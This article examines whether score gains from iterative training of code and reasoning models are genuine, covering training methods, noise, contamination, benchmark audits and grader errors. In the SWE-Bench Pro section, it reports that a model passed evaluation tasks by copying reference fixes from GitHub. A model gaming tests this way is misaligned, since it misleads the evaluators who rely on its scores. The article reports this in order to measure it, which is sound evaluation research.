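# Measuring genuine capability gain in iteratively improved code and reasoning models

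## How models are improved in rounds, and why a score can rise

Code and reasoning models are large language models that developers train to write programs or to work step by step through hard problems, typically in mathematics. Much of this training runs in rounds. In each round, the model attempts a batch of problems, a program marks the attempts right or wrong, and the developers train the model on the result. The next round uses the updated model. When the developers test the model after enough rounds, it usually scores higher than before.

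A model's score can rise because the model has become better at solving problems, because it has practised on the problems in the test, or because it has learned to write its answer where the marking program looks for it. On a short test, luck alone can move the score by ten points. Measuring genuine capability gain means working out which of these happened.

### Inside a round

A round starts from the training pool, the problems the model practises on. A program must be able to check the answer to each problem. The answer can be a final number or formula in mathematics, or code that is checked with unit tests, which are small checks that run the code on known inputs.

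Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, divide each round into three phases. First, the model generates several answers to each problem (50 in their experiments), which differ because generation is partly random. Next, a grader, the program that marks answers right or wrong, sorts them. The correct answers become training data, sometimes paired with incorrect ones as examples of what to avoid. Finally, training updates the model's parameters to make the correct answers more likely. In mathematics, the grader usually checks only the final answer, so a flawed argument that reaches the right answer counts as correct. Wu and colleagues repeated these rounds on problem sets covering common sense, mathematics and code. Scores generally rose, then levelled off or declined after four or five rounds.

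An early template is STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022). They prompted GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to write out its reasoning before each answer. They kept the reasoning that ended in the correct answer, fine-tuned the original GPT-J on it (trained it to reproduce that text), and repeated the process with the improved model until the score stopped rising. A problem that the model always fails contributes no training data, so the loop stalls once the model stops solving new ones. For such problems, they showed the model the correct answer, asked for reasoning that leads there, and deleted the hint from the training example. After 16 rounds on adding numbers of up to five digits, accuracy reached 89.5%, against 76.3% for a version trained on answers without reasoning.

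Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model by rewarding correct answers instead of having it copy good ones. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, gives a reward of 10 for an answer that the grader accepts and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a large RLVR run. Each training step took 32 problems and sampled 16 answers to each. The algorithm compared each answer with the others in its group by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an adjusted reward of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. After 10,400 steps, the model's score on AIME 2024,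 a 30-problem American high-school contest, had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

If all 16 answers to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every answer scores exactly the average and the model learns nothing from the correctness reward. Developers therefore often filter out such problems. *KARL* (2026), a project on knowledge agents, dropped every problem that the starting model solved in all of 16 tries or in none. The remaining problems are a selected set, which matters when anyone later measures gains on them.

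Unlike both of these methods, majority-vote training does not need correct answers on file. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 answers to each problem, took the most common one as the label, and rewarded answers that matched it. Most rewards can be correct even when the label is often wrong. On AIME 2024, the vote initially found the right answer only 37% of the time, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct, because the model's wrong answers were so scattered that most of them also differed from the wrong label and rightly went unrewarded. The rewards become less reliable when the wrong answers agree. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that on complex problems the majority can reflect a systematic mistake, which the reward then reinforces, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time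 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites later reports of outright collapse.

In distillation, a stronger model writes worked solutions and a weaker model learns to reproduce them. DeepSeek fine-tuned a family of smaller models on about 800,000 samples curated with R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a model of the same size trained directly with large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0%, figures that *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes from DeepSeek's report. Distillation brings in reasoning that the model may never have produced by itself, whereas in STaR, RLVR and majority voting the model sees only its own attempts plus a verdict or, in STaR's case, a hint. Distillation is therefore a natural comparison for the other methods. *Phantom Gains* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026)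 compared STaR, majority-vote fine-tuning and distillation on the same 8-billion-parameter model, for three rounds of 256 problems each.

### What a score is, and how far luck can move it

The solve rate of a problem is the probability that one sampled answer to it is correct. This probability can only be estimated from samples. If 5 of 16 answers are correct, the estimate is 0.31. Pass@1, the usual headline score, is the average solve rate over all problems in a test.

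Two kinds of luck enter that average. The test contains these problems and not others of the same kind, and the model happened to produce these answers and not others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the test problems as a random draw from a large unseen population and adds the two together. Write p for the solve rate, N for the number of problems and k for the number of answers sampled per problem. The standard error of the score, its typical distance from the value that the whole population would give, is

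SE = √( [ Var(p) + E(p(1 − p))/k ] / N )

Var(p) measures how much solve rates differ from problem to problem. E(p(1 − p)) is the average variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, and sampling more answers per problem shrinks its contribution to the score's variance.

If a model answers 30 problems once each and scores about 50%, the standard error is about 9 points. With k = 1, the two terms in the bracket add up to the mean times one minus the mean, however the difficulty is spread, so the bracket equals 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Dividing by 30 gives 0.0083, and the square root is 0.091. A conventional 95% interval then runs from roughly 32% to 68%, yet papers sometimes report such scores to one decimal place.

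Sampling more answers per problem reduces the standard error of a score, but only up to a limit. In Miller's worked example, solve rates (p) are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(p) is 1/12 and E(p(1 − p)) is 1/6. With 30 problems, the standard error is 6.5 points with four answers each and 5.6 with sixteen. Even with infinitely many answers it would be 5.3, and only adding problems could reduce it further.

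In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much scores vary by chance when a model answers the same problems repeatedly. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest on contests of 30 and 40 problems. The upper figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because independent answers to 30 problems cannot have a standard deviation above about 9 points. They also re-tested several small models that had gone through further reinforcement learning, and found that the improvements on AIME 2024 fell within the range of scores from repeated runs of the starting model.

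A before-and-after comparison is even less certain, because both scores carry error. If the errors are independent, the 9 points of error in each score become 13 in the difference. Giving both models the same problems and comparing their results on each one reduces this error, because the difficulty common to both models cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calculates the effect for HumanEval, a test of 164 Python problems. With one answer per problem and no pairing, two models near 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing the problems and averaging over many answers lowers that to between 2 and 4 points. Even then, 30 problems may be too few. *KACE* (2026) used paired comparisons on AIME 2025 and reported that every margin favoured its method but none was conclusive.

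### Why a score goes up

Six things can raise a score, and a single before-and-after number can mix all of them.

- The model solves more reliably what it could already solve sometimes. A problem whose solve rate goes from 0.2 to 0.6 adds to pass@1 although the model had a correct solution within range all along.
- The model reaches problems that it did not solve before in the same number of tries.
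- Training included the tested problems, or near copies of them.
- The answers leaked. Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in the training data, lets a model recall an answer instead of working it out.
- The format changed. The model now finishes within the token limit (the cap on the length of its answer), or states its result in a form that the grader recognises.
- Chance or selection did it, for instance because the developers reported the best of several versions, or measured the gain on problems they had picked for low scores.

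Researchers have measured the balance between reliability and reach most carefully. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) compared 20 released models with the ones they started from, using eight answers per problem. When the starting model had enough tokens to finish its answers, the gain on physics problems came mostly from reliability. Newly solved problems added at most 2.1 points on any of four physics and mathematics sets.

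Researchers can train a model on a test openly. Zuo and colleagues trained on the test questions without the answers, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They also trained the same model on MATH-500 with the true answers, a deliberate leak. The two curves nearly coincided, so an outsider could not have told from the size of the gain which kind of training had taken place. Some of the improvement extended beyond the test questions, because a model trained on one benchmark also did better on the others. But when Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, its score on them fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

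The same experiments contain a likely format effect. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH-500 problems and 36.3% of the medium-difficulty ones, although a model limited by mathematical skill should do better on the easier problems. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens under a cap of 3,072. After training on those problems, its answers averaged 624 tokens and accuracy was 71.2%. Much of that gain probably came from finishing within the cap and giving a readable answer.

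*Tulu 3* shows a milder mixture. Its training pool included the training problems of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, in the same prompt format as the test. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K's separate test problems, while its average over all benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8. The developers chose that version by its performance on two of the benchmarks they reported, so the reported scores also reflect a little selection.

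### What counts as a genuine gain

As a working definition based on the list, a gain is genuine when the model is more likely than an unchanged model to produce correct solutions to problems that training did not target. This excludes gains from practice on the test or leaked answers, because training targeted those problems. It also excludes answers that suit the grader better without being more correct. Genuine gains can still be narrow. *Tulu 3*'s three-point rise on GSM8K may well be a genuine gain in grade-school arithmetic, but it is very little evidence of a gain in mathematics in general.

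The comparison with an unchanged model matters because results can change between runs without any training. Xu and colleagues tested an untrained model twice on 200 problems, one answer each time, using the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. Nine problems went from solved to unsolved and six went the other way. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of systems that revise themselves, Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) also ask that the gain persist through later revisions. They note that the score a system uses to accept its own updates can rise while correctness by an outside measure falls.

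Researchers disagree about whether reliability counts as capability. Some count only newly solved problems. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, treat a problem as within a model's scope if any of many sampled answers is correct (pass@k). By that standard, they find that RLVR makes models more efficient but not able to do anything new. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion as solving a problem that the base model (the model before training) cannot solve with any number of samples, and classes everything else as efficiency. Taken literally, this definition is too strict to use because, as Yue and colleagues concede, even random text would eventually contain a correct solution. "Cannot solve" therefore has to mean "did not solve within a stated number of tries".

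*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that greater reliability can itself create a capability. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time, independently. It will complete all 50 about once in 70,000 attempts, so 1,000 samples would almost certainly all fail. If its accuracy on each step rises to 98%, it will succeed 36% of the time. The model can now solve the problem in a few attempts, though it has learned no new step. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) would reserve the word "creation" for larger changes, such as a new way of searching for solutions, or new information and tools.

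The working definition counts reliability as part of capability, because a model that produces working code nine times in ten is more useful than one that does so twice in ten. Whether training also lets a model solve problems it couldn't solve before is a separate question, and claims about it are often more confident than the evidence supports. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a 30-problem test in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while the share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries fell from 0.667 to 0.633. It presents this pattern as a complete account of what reinforcement learning does, but the fall is a difference of one problem, from 20 solved to 19.

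## Keeping test problems separate from training

A gain counts as genuine only on problems that training did not target, so anyone who reports one has to know what the model trained on. Developers assemble the training pool themselves and can search it for test problems. The pre-training data, the large collection of web text and code from which the base model learned, is much harder to check, and outsiders rarely see it.

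Test problems that leaked into the pre-training data can distort a before-and-after comparison, even though both versions of the model had the same chance to memorise the answers. Later training can make a model better at retrieving what it memorised, and the better retrieval then looks like a gain in capability. This probably happened in many experiments on Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba.

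### Degrees of separation

Test problems can be closer to the training data or further from it. The table runs roughly from nearest to furthest.

| Test problems | What a gain on them shows | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The training problems themselves | The model took something from these problems | Memorised answers |
| Unseen problems from the same source | The learning carries over to problems of that style | Near copies on both sides of the split |
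| Unseen problems that passed a search for near duplicates | The same, with copies less likely | Rewordings that the search missed; leaks in pre-training |
| Problems written after the training data ended | The model did not simply recall these answers | New problems that rework old ones |
| Altered versions of known problems | The skill survives new names, numbers or wording | Memory of the general solution |
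| Harder or different kinds of problem | The skill transfers | A better answer format or longer answers |
| Private problems | Nobody trained on a public copy | Close resemblance to public problems |

The increase in GSM8K scores in *Tulu 3* belongs in the second row. It could reflect a genuine but narrow gain even if the model didn't improve on different kinds of problems.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combines several kinds of separation. Engineers wrote 100 new programming tasks for codebases they knew, and most of the tasks start from versions of the code dated August or September 2026. The researchers kept the solutions unpublished and withheld 76 of the tasks altogether.

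Separating test problems from training data by date works only while new problems keep being added. LiveCodeBench, a 2024 benchmark, made this method popular for code by recording when each contest problem appeared, so that evaluators could score a model only on problems newer than its training data. The last public set from LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder relative, covers July to September 2025, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on code quality. Evaluators who want a clean split for a 2026 model therefore have to collect newer contest problems, though two benchmarks of repair tasks, SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live, still add problems. For a model trained in rounds, the test problems must be newer than the data used in any round, which can be many months newer than the base model's official cutoff.

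Developers also weaken this separation when they repeatedly use the same test to choose between versions of a model, even if they never train on the test problems.

### How to detect contamination

The most direct check is to compare texts. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a benchmark for reviewing code changes, converts each change into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and excludes any whose similarity to known benchmark repositories exceeds 0.85 (identical texts score 1). Vrdoljak and colleagues screened their tasks against 93 public benchmark datasets. Because the evaluators don't have the models' training data, both checks compare new tasks only with other benchmarks. They can show that a task is not a copy of a known test problem, but not that no model has seen it. Any similarity threshold can also miss a reworded or translated copy, or exclude a different problem because it shares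 vocabulary with a known one.

Researchers without the training data can instead test whether a model has memorized the problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the opening of a mathematics problem and counted how often the models reproduced the rest word for word. For comparison, they ran the same test on Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta.

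| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first 60% shown | Llama-3.1-8B, first 60% shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first 80% shown | Llama-3.1-8B, first 80% shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% | 65.8% | 17.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% | 56.7% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The results in the 60% columns are hard to explain without contamination. Qwen completed more than half of the MATH-500 problems exactly, but none of the problems in the two newest sets. The 80% columns show why the test needs a reference model. Llama completed 3 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, although the contest took place after the model's release. This is presumably because the last few words of a contest question are often easy to guess.

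Wu and colleagues also checked whether the continuation contained the right answer. Given only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% correctly, against 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, Qwen answered 2.0% correctly and Llama 1.0%. Some of Qwen's replies to incomplete questions included full chains of reasoning and working code, which suggests that the training data held worked solutions as well as questions.

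A completion test can miss contamination, because a model may have seen a solution many times without being able to recite the question, especially if the copies differed in wording. Recitation also doesn't show how much the exposure raised the model's score, since the model might have solved the problem anyway.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to programming, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from public Python projects. Human experts revealed each report to a model piece by piece, without the code, and judged whether the model supplied details that the prompt had not yet disclosed. Every model tested showed some evidence of recall on more than 65% of the tasks. That figure probably overstates recall, because it counts naming the affected file or function, which a model might do from general knowledge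 of a popular library. Details of the actual fix or its tests are stronger evidence, and these appeared on more than 18% of the tasks.

A third approach compares a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff. It works without access to the training data and even if the model can't recite the problems, so it can detect exposure that the other checks miss. However, scores may also be lower on the later problems because those problems are harder.

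### When training brings out memorised answers

The Qwen2.5 result matters for training in rounds because much of the early research on RLVR used these models and MATH-500. Several groups had reported that Qwen2.5 improved even when the rewards were useless. Wu and colleagues reproduced this effect by giving each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random with equal probability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose noticeably, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained little or got worse.

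They considered that either Qwen was so strong at mathematics that any training helped it, or training was bringing out answers it had memorised. To test these explanations, they wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps, which no model could have seen. They trained Qwen on 700 expressions of a given length and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 answers from the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable improvements on 5-step problems that mostly disappeared at 10 steps, and reversed rewards made performance collapse.

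Their proposed mechanism is a safety limit in the training algorithm, which pushes a token's probability back when it moves more than 20% from its previous value. (A token is a word or piece of a word.) For a token with a probability of 0.5, the permitted band runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and under random rewards the upward and downward pushes roughly cancel. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02. No probability can exceed 1, so the downward push never acts and the token tends to become even more likely. Random rewards therefore reinforce outputs the model was already very likely to produce, which include the correct answer if it has memorised the solution.

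The evidence that Qwen memorised MATH-500 is strong, but the evidence that memory explains the whole effect of random rewards is weaker, because the arithmetic experiment changed more than the leak. Long calculations differ from competition problems, and Wu and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses instead of marking answers simply right or wrong. Random rewards might fail on arithmetic even if they help on unseen competition problems. A set of new competition problems would have been a closer control.

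Second, much of the apparent gain came from format. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored far worse when Wu and colleagues put the questions in its official chat template, the markers that separate a user's turn from the model's. Training mostly brought the score back to what the untrained model achieved without the template. They interpret this as a sign of memorization, but a model that was only learning to handle the template would improve in the same way.

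Both effects probably inflated the gain that Zuo and colleagues reported for the same model on MATH-500. The model started at 46.7% in their experiment, below the 53.6% that Wu and colleagues measured with two-fifths of every question missing. The prompts and sampling settings differed, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but a model that does better on partial questions than on whole ones is a poor baseline for measuring improvement.

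Qwen2.5 still appears to have been capable at mathematics. Wu and colleagues credit it with strong results on AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench, where they found no sign of memorisation.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was the standard test of programming ability from 2024 until early 2026. Each task gives a model a codebase and a description of a problem with it. The model must change the code, and the change is accepted if it passes hidden tests from the original project. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and others check that nothing else broke. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier version, and kept 500.

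By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks, OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every fault they reported.

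They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks:

- In 35.5% (49 tasks), the tests were too narrow: they demanded details of one particular solution and rejected other correct ones. In one case the tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that the task description never mentioned.
- In 18.8% (26 tasks), the tests were too wide: they checked for things that the description did not ask for. One original code change had fixed three separate problems. The description covered one of them, but the tests covered all three.
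- The remaining 5.1% (7 tasks) had other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3, a strong model, struggled with. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the full 500. This is a minimum, because the audit skipped the other tasks and so would have missed most tests that were too easy to pass. It is still higher than the 5–10% error rate that the research group Epoch AI had previously estimated. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

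OpenAI also looked for contamination after noticing that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named edit_only, which the task description didn't clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model mentioned that this parameter might have been added in version 4.1 of the web framework Django, which was correct.

OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the reference fix and 15 turns to draw out task-specific information. One judge model rated how much of this information each model revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models reproduced parts of the original material for some tasks. GPT-5.2 gave the exact fix after seeing a short piece of a task description. Claude Opus 4.5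 named the right file and function and quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers, from the task's ID alone. These examples prove that the models had been exposed to some of the material, but OpenAI didn't publish a rate, so they don't show how much of any model's score came from memory.

Prior exposure to a test problem helps most when the task is underspecified. A capable model can work out the fix from a complete description, so having seen it before adds little. But if the tests require a function name that appears nowhere in the description, the model needs either a lucky guess or prior knowledge of the fix.

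Suppose a strong model solves 95% of the 418 other tasks unaided and none of the 82 flawed ones. Memorizing the fixes for all 418 would raise its score on the full benchmark by about 4 points, while memorizing those for the 82 would raise it by about 16. As models get better at the sound tasks, the differences between their scores depend more and more on the flawed ones, and therefore on which models have seen the fixes.

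*Beyond Passing Tests* reports that the top score had reached 97%, or 485 of 500 tasks, by September 2026. The leading model must therefore have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had called extremely difficult or impossible. Memorization could explain this, and better guesses about what the tests require or overly severe reviewers could also partly explain it. In any of these cases, a rise from 81% to 97% on this benchmark is very weak evidence of better programming skill.

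### What replaced it

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. Its 731 public tasks come from actively maintained projects in several languages. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro Public* page, the top models scored around 23% at launch, when they were already above 70% on SWE-bench Verified. Scale also set aside tasks from the private codebases of start-ups.

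The recommendation lasted five months. A day after the recommendation appeared, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an AI-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. Many tests barely checked the requested feature. One enforced a bug from the original code, which treated "is not one of" the same as "is one of". The benchmark had copied the original programmers' tests, so a correct solution would fail.

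In July 2026 OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after the best score on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, and investigating agents and a researcher confirmed that 200 of them were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review by five engineers per task found 249 broken tasks (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

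Answers also leaked outside training, because models working on these tasks could sometimes look up the real fix on the internet or in the project's stored history. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading model that copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. The 114 lost passes equal nearly 16 percentage points on a 731-task benchmark. The paper also cites a parallel repair effort in which blocking such leaks turned 186 of a model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes. Chance alone would have produced about equal numbers.

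Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Such repairs can also raise a score without any change in the model. They examined the corrected instructions for 27 tasks. Every system they had tested on the old version failed 18 of these, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18. A before-and-after comparison must therefore use the same version of a test.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in the repaired set. The new procedure stops models from looking up fixes during the test, but Dan and colleagues acknowledge that it can't remove what the models memorised in training, as the fixes were public before any of these models existed.

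Other groups now commission new tasks instead of collecting old fixes. Epoch AI says that Datacurve's DeepSWE has 113 original tasks whose solutions were never added to the public projects. When it appeared in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 70%, sixteen points ahead of the next model, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*. By November, Vrdoljak and colleagues found four models within a point of each other at about 72%. On their own benchmark, ExpertCrowd-SWE, the best model scores 67.3% with partial credit. But they chose its final 100 tasks to be hard for current models, so the lower scores don't show that other benchmarks are inflated.

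### Whether new problems are just harder

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified and 17.3% of 110 tasks written after its release. Contamination, harder tasks, or both could explain the gap of nearly 30 points, so simply comparing a model's scores on older and newer tasks can mislead.

Chen and colleagues altered the old tasks by rewording the descriptions, renaming the files, functions and classes, reordering the code, and rewriting the parts near the fault to look different but behave identically. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8% to 35.6%. Two other models tested on the full benchmark lost 6.0 and 8.4 points. A fourth lost 14.4 points, but only on 300 tasks picked for the strongest signs of leakage. Of the individual changes, renaming lowered scores the most and rewording the descriptions had almost no effect. In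 one Django task, the model needed 217 actions instead of 37 to reach the same fix.

Scrambled names could make any codebase harder to work with, so Chen and colleagues applied the same changes to the 110 newer tasks. GPT-5.4-mini again solved 17.3%, or 19 tasks. If the changes lowered every score by 11 percentage points, it would have solved about 12 fewer. If they removed a quarter of its successes, as they did on the old tasks, it would have solved only four or five fewer, and chance could easily hide a loss of that size. The result is encouraging, but one model and 19 solved tasks are too little evidence to settle whether the changes themselves make tasks harder.

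The alterations may also remove a legitimate advantage, since a programmer who knows Django well works faster in it. Renaming everything takes away that familiarity along with any memory of the fixes. The 11-point drop is therefore better read as the effect of losing all familiarity with the project, including leaked answers.

A reference model offers a more general solution. Take a second model that is unlikely to have seen either set of problems, and subtract its drop from that of the model under suspicion:

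excess drop = (suspect's old score − suspect's new score) − (reference's old score − reference's new score)

Suppose the suspect model scores 80% on the old problems and 60% on the new ones, while the reference model scores 50% and 40%. The new problems are evidently harder, which explains 10 of the suspect model's 20 lost points and leaves the other 10 unexplained. Subtracting the reference model's drop works best when the two models start from similar scores, because a model that already scores close to zero can't drop much further.

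Human solve rates can help show whether a new test is as hard as the one it is compared with. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new grade-school math problems modelled on GSM8K, and checked that people solved both sets at similar rates. Difficulty was therefore an unlikely explanation when several families of models scored lower on the new problems. The strongest models of the time showed little or no drop.

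A gain from training is measured first against the base model. Suppose the base model scores 50% on old problems and 20% on new ones, and the trained version scores 70% and 40%. The new problems may well be harder, but they are equally hard for both versions, and the gain is 20 points on both sets. If the trained version instead scored 70% and 21%, the gain on the old problems might come from recalling them, or the new problems might be too hard for a real improvement to show. Training a second family of models in the same way, one not suspected of having seen the old problems, helps to distinguish these explanations. Wu and colleagues recommend this for all research of this kind. In their own comparison, random rewards appeared to teach mathematics to Qwen but not to Llama.

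## Graders, answer formats and token limits

The grader's mistakes can distort a measurement even when the problems are new. In mathematics, the grader has to find the final answer in a response that may be several pages long and decide whether it equals the reference answer. If training changes how often the grader gets this wrong, the score changes even if the model solves no more problems than before.

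### Correct answers that graders reject

Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) ran into these grading mistakes in *MATH-Beyond* while collecting problems that small open models can't solve. Before calling a problem unsolved, they had to make sure the grader hadn't missed a correct answer. They went through a 7-billion-parameter model's output and found seven kinds of error. Most of the graders look for the answer in a box that the model creates with a formatting command.

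| Correct answer | What the model wrote | Why the grader rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or 13 | Both values | It reads only one of them |
| 150 | 50, then 100, then 150 | It takes an earlier value |
| 42 | 42, and later 84 | It takes the last value |
| 25 | 20, corrected to 25 | It keeps the first value |
| 3, 4, 5 in any order | 5, 3, 4 | It requires the same order |
| 4 | 4 in a box | It requires the word "Answer:" |
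| C) 1000 | C | It requires the full text of the option |

A comparison of eight graders from popular training and evaluation software found that all eight reject the bare letter in a multiple-choice question, and seven require answers to be in the same order as the reference. If a response contains several answers, the training library TRL grades the first, while VERL, another training library, grades the last. A model that boxes its intermediate results will therefore score badly under TRL's grader until training stops it from doing so, and the higher score then reflects a change in formatting.

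The 42-then-84 case is debatable, because a model that ends on 84 has arguably answered 84. A grader that accepts any boxed value would also reward a model for listing guesses.

Rejections like these are common. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of grader errors. In mathematics, at least 99% of the answers that rule-based graders accept are correct, but on average the graders reject 7–14% of correct answers. On general science questions, they reject 42–65% of correct answers. In one audit, the auditors rewrote correct answers in equivalent forms and gave the same set to four configurations of widely used graders, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

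If evaluators have saved both models' answers, they can easily correct for format differences by regrading the answers with one tolerant grader, without sampling anything new. If a gain of 12 points shrinks to 4, the other 8 came from format. They should also read some of the answers on which the strict and tolerant graders disagree, since the tolerant one may accept wrong answers.

### Gains from meaningless rewards

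Wu and colleagues' experiments with random rewards followed a finding by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Spurious Rewards*. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards, some deliberately useless, and tested it on MATH-500, where it initially scored 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised the score by 29.1 points. Rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4, and rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong label raised it by 24.1. Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo models gained little from the useless rewards or got worse.

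Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement from random rewards mainly to a habit of the Qwen model. In 65% of its answers, it wrote Python code that it could not run and then predicted the output. These answers were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. The researchers got much of the same improvement without training by making every answer begin with a sentence announcing a solution in Python, which raised the score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct from 36.8% to 8.2%.

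Some of Qwen's gain may come from putting answers in a format the grader can read. Under the default prompt, the grader could read only 78.9% of the untrained model's answers. If it marked the rest wrong, the model's 49.4% score means that 63% of its readable answers were right. If the unreadable answers were equally accurate, making them readable would have added 13 points, close to the 13.8 points the model gained from a reward for putting anything in a box. But the match may be a coincidence. When Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only in responses without Python, the gain disappeared. This suggests that the increase in code mattered more than the boxes, although banning code also took away the model's best method.

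The prompt alone made a large difference. The untrained model scored 68.8% when a paragraph of "lorem ipsum" filler text was placed before each question, an improvement nearly as large as the one from random rewards. The share of readable answers rose only to 84.1%, so the model must also have given better answers, for reasons nobody has explained.

If adding meaningless Latin to the prompt raises a base model's score by 19 points, the original score understated what the model could do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made this objection to seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*. In most of them, the reported score of the base model was well below what Qwen's developers or Hochlehnert and colleagues had measured. In quite a few, the trained model did worse than a properly tested base model. Some of the higher base scores came from prompts with worked examples,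 which the trained models may not have had. Chandak and colleagues reply that training should at least beat the gain from adding such examples, which requires no training.

Graphcore Research's summary of *Spurious Rewards* gives 64.3% as the corrected base score on MATH-500. The table shows gains recalculated from that score.

| What Shao and colleagues rewarded | Gain over 49.4% | Gain over 64.3% |
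|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 | 12.2 |
| A known wrong answer | 24.1 | 9.2 |
| Random answers | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 | −1.1 |

The right-hand column probably understates the gains, because the trained models might also have scored higher with a better prompt. Still, changing the baseline removes about half of the gain from correct rewards and more than two-thirds of the gain from random rewards.

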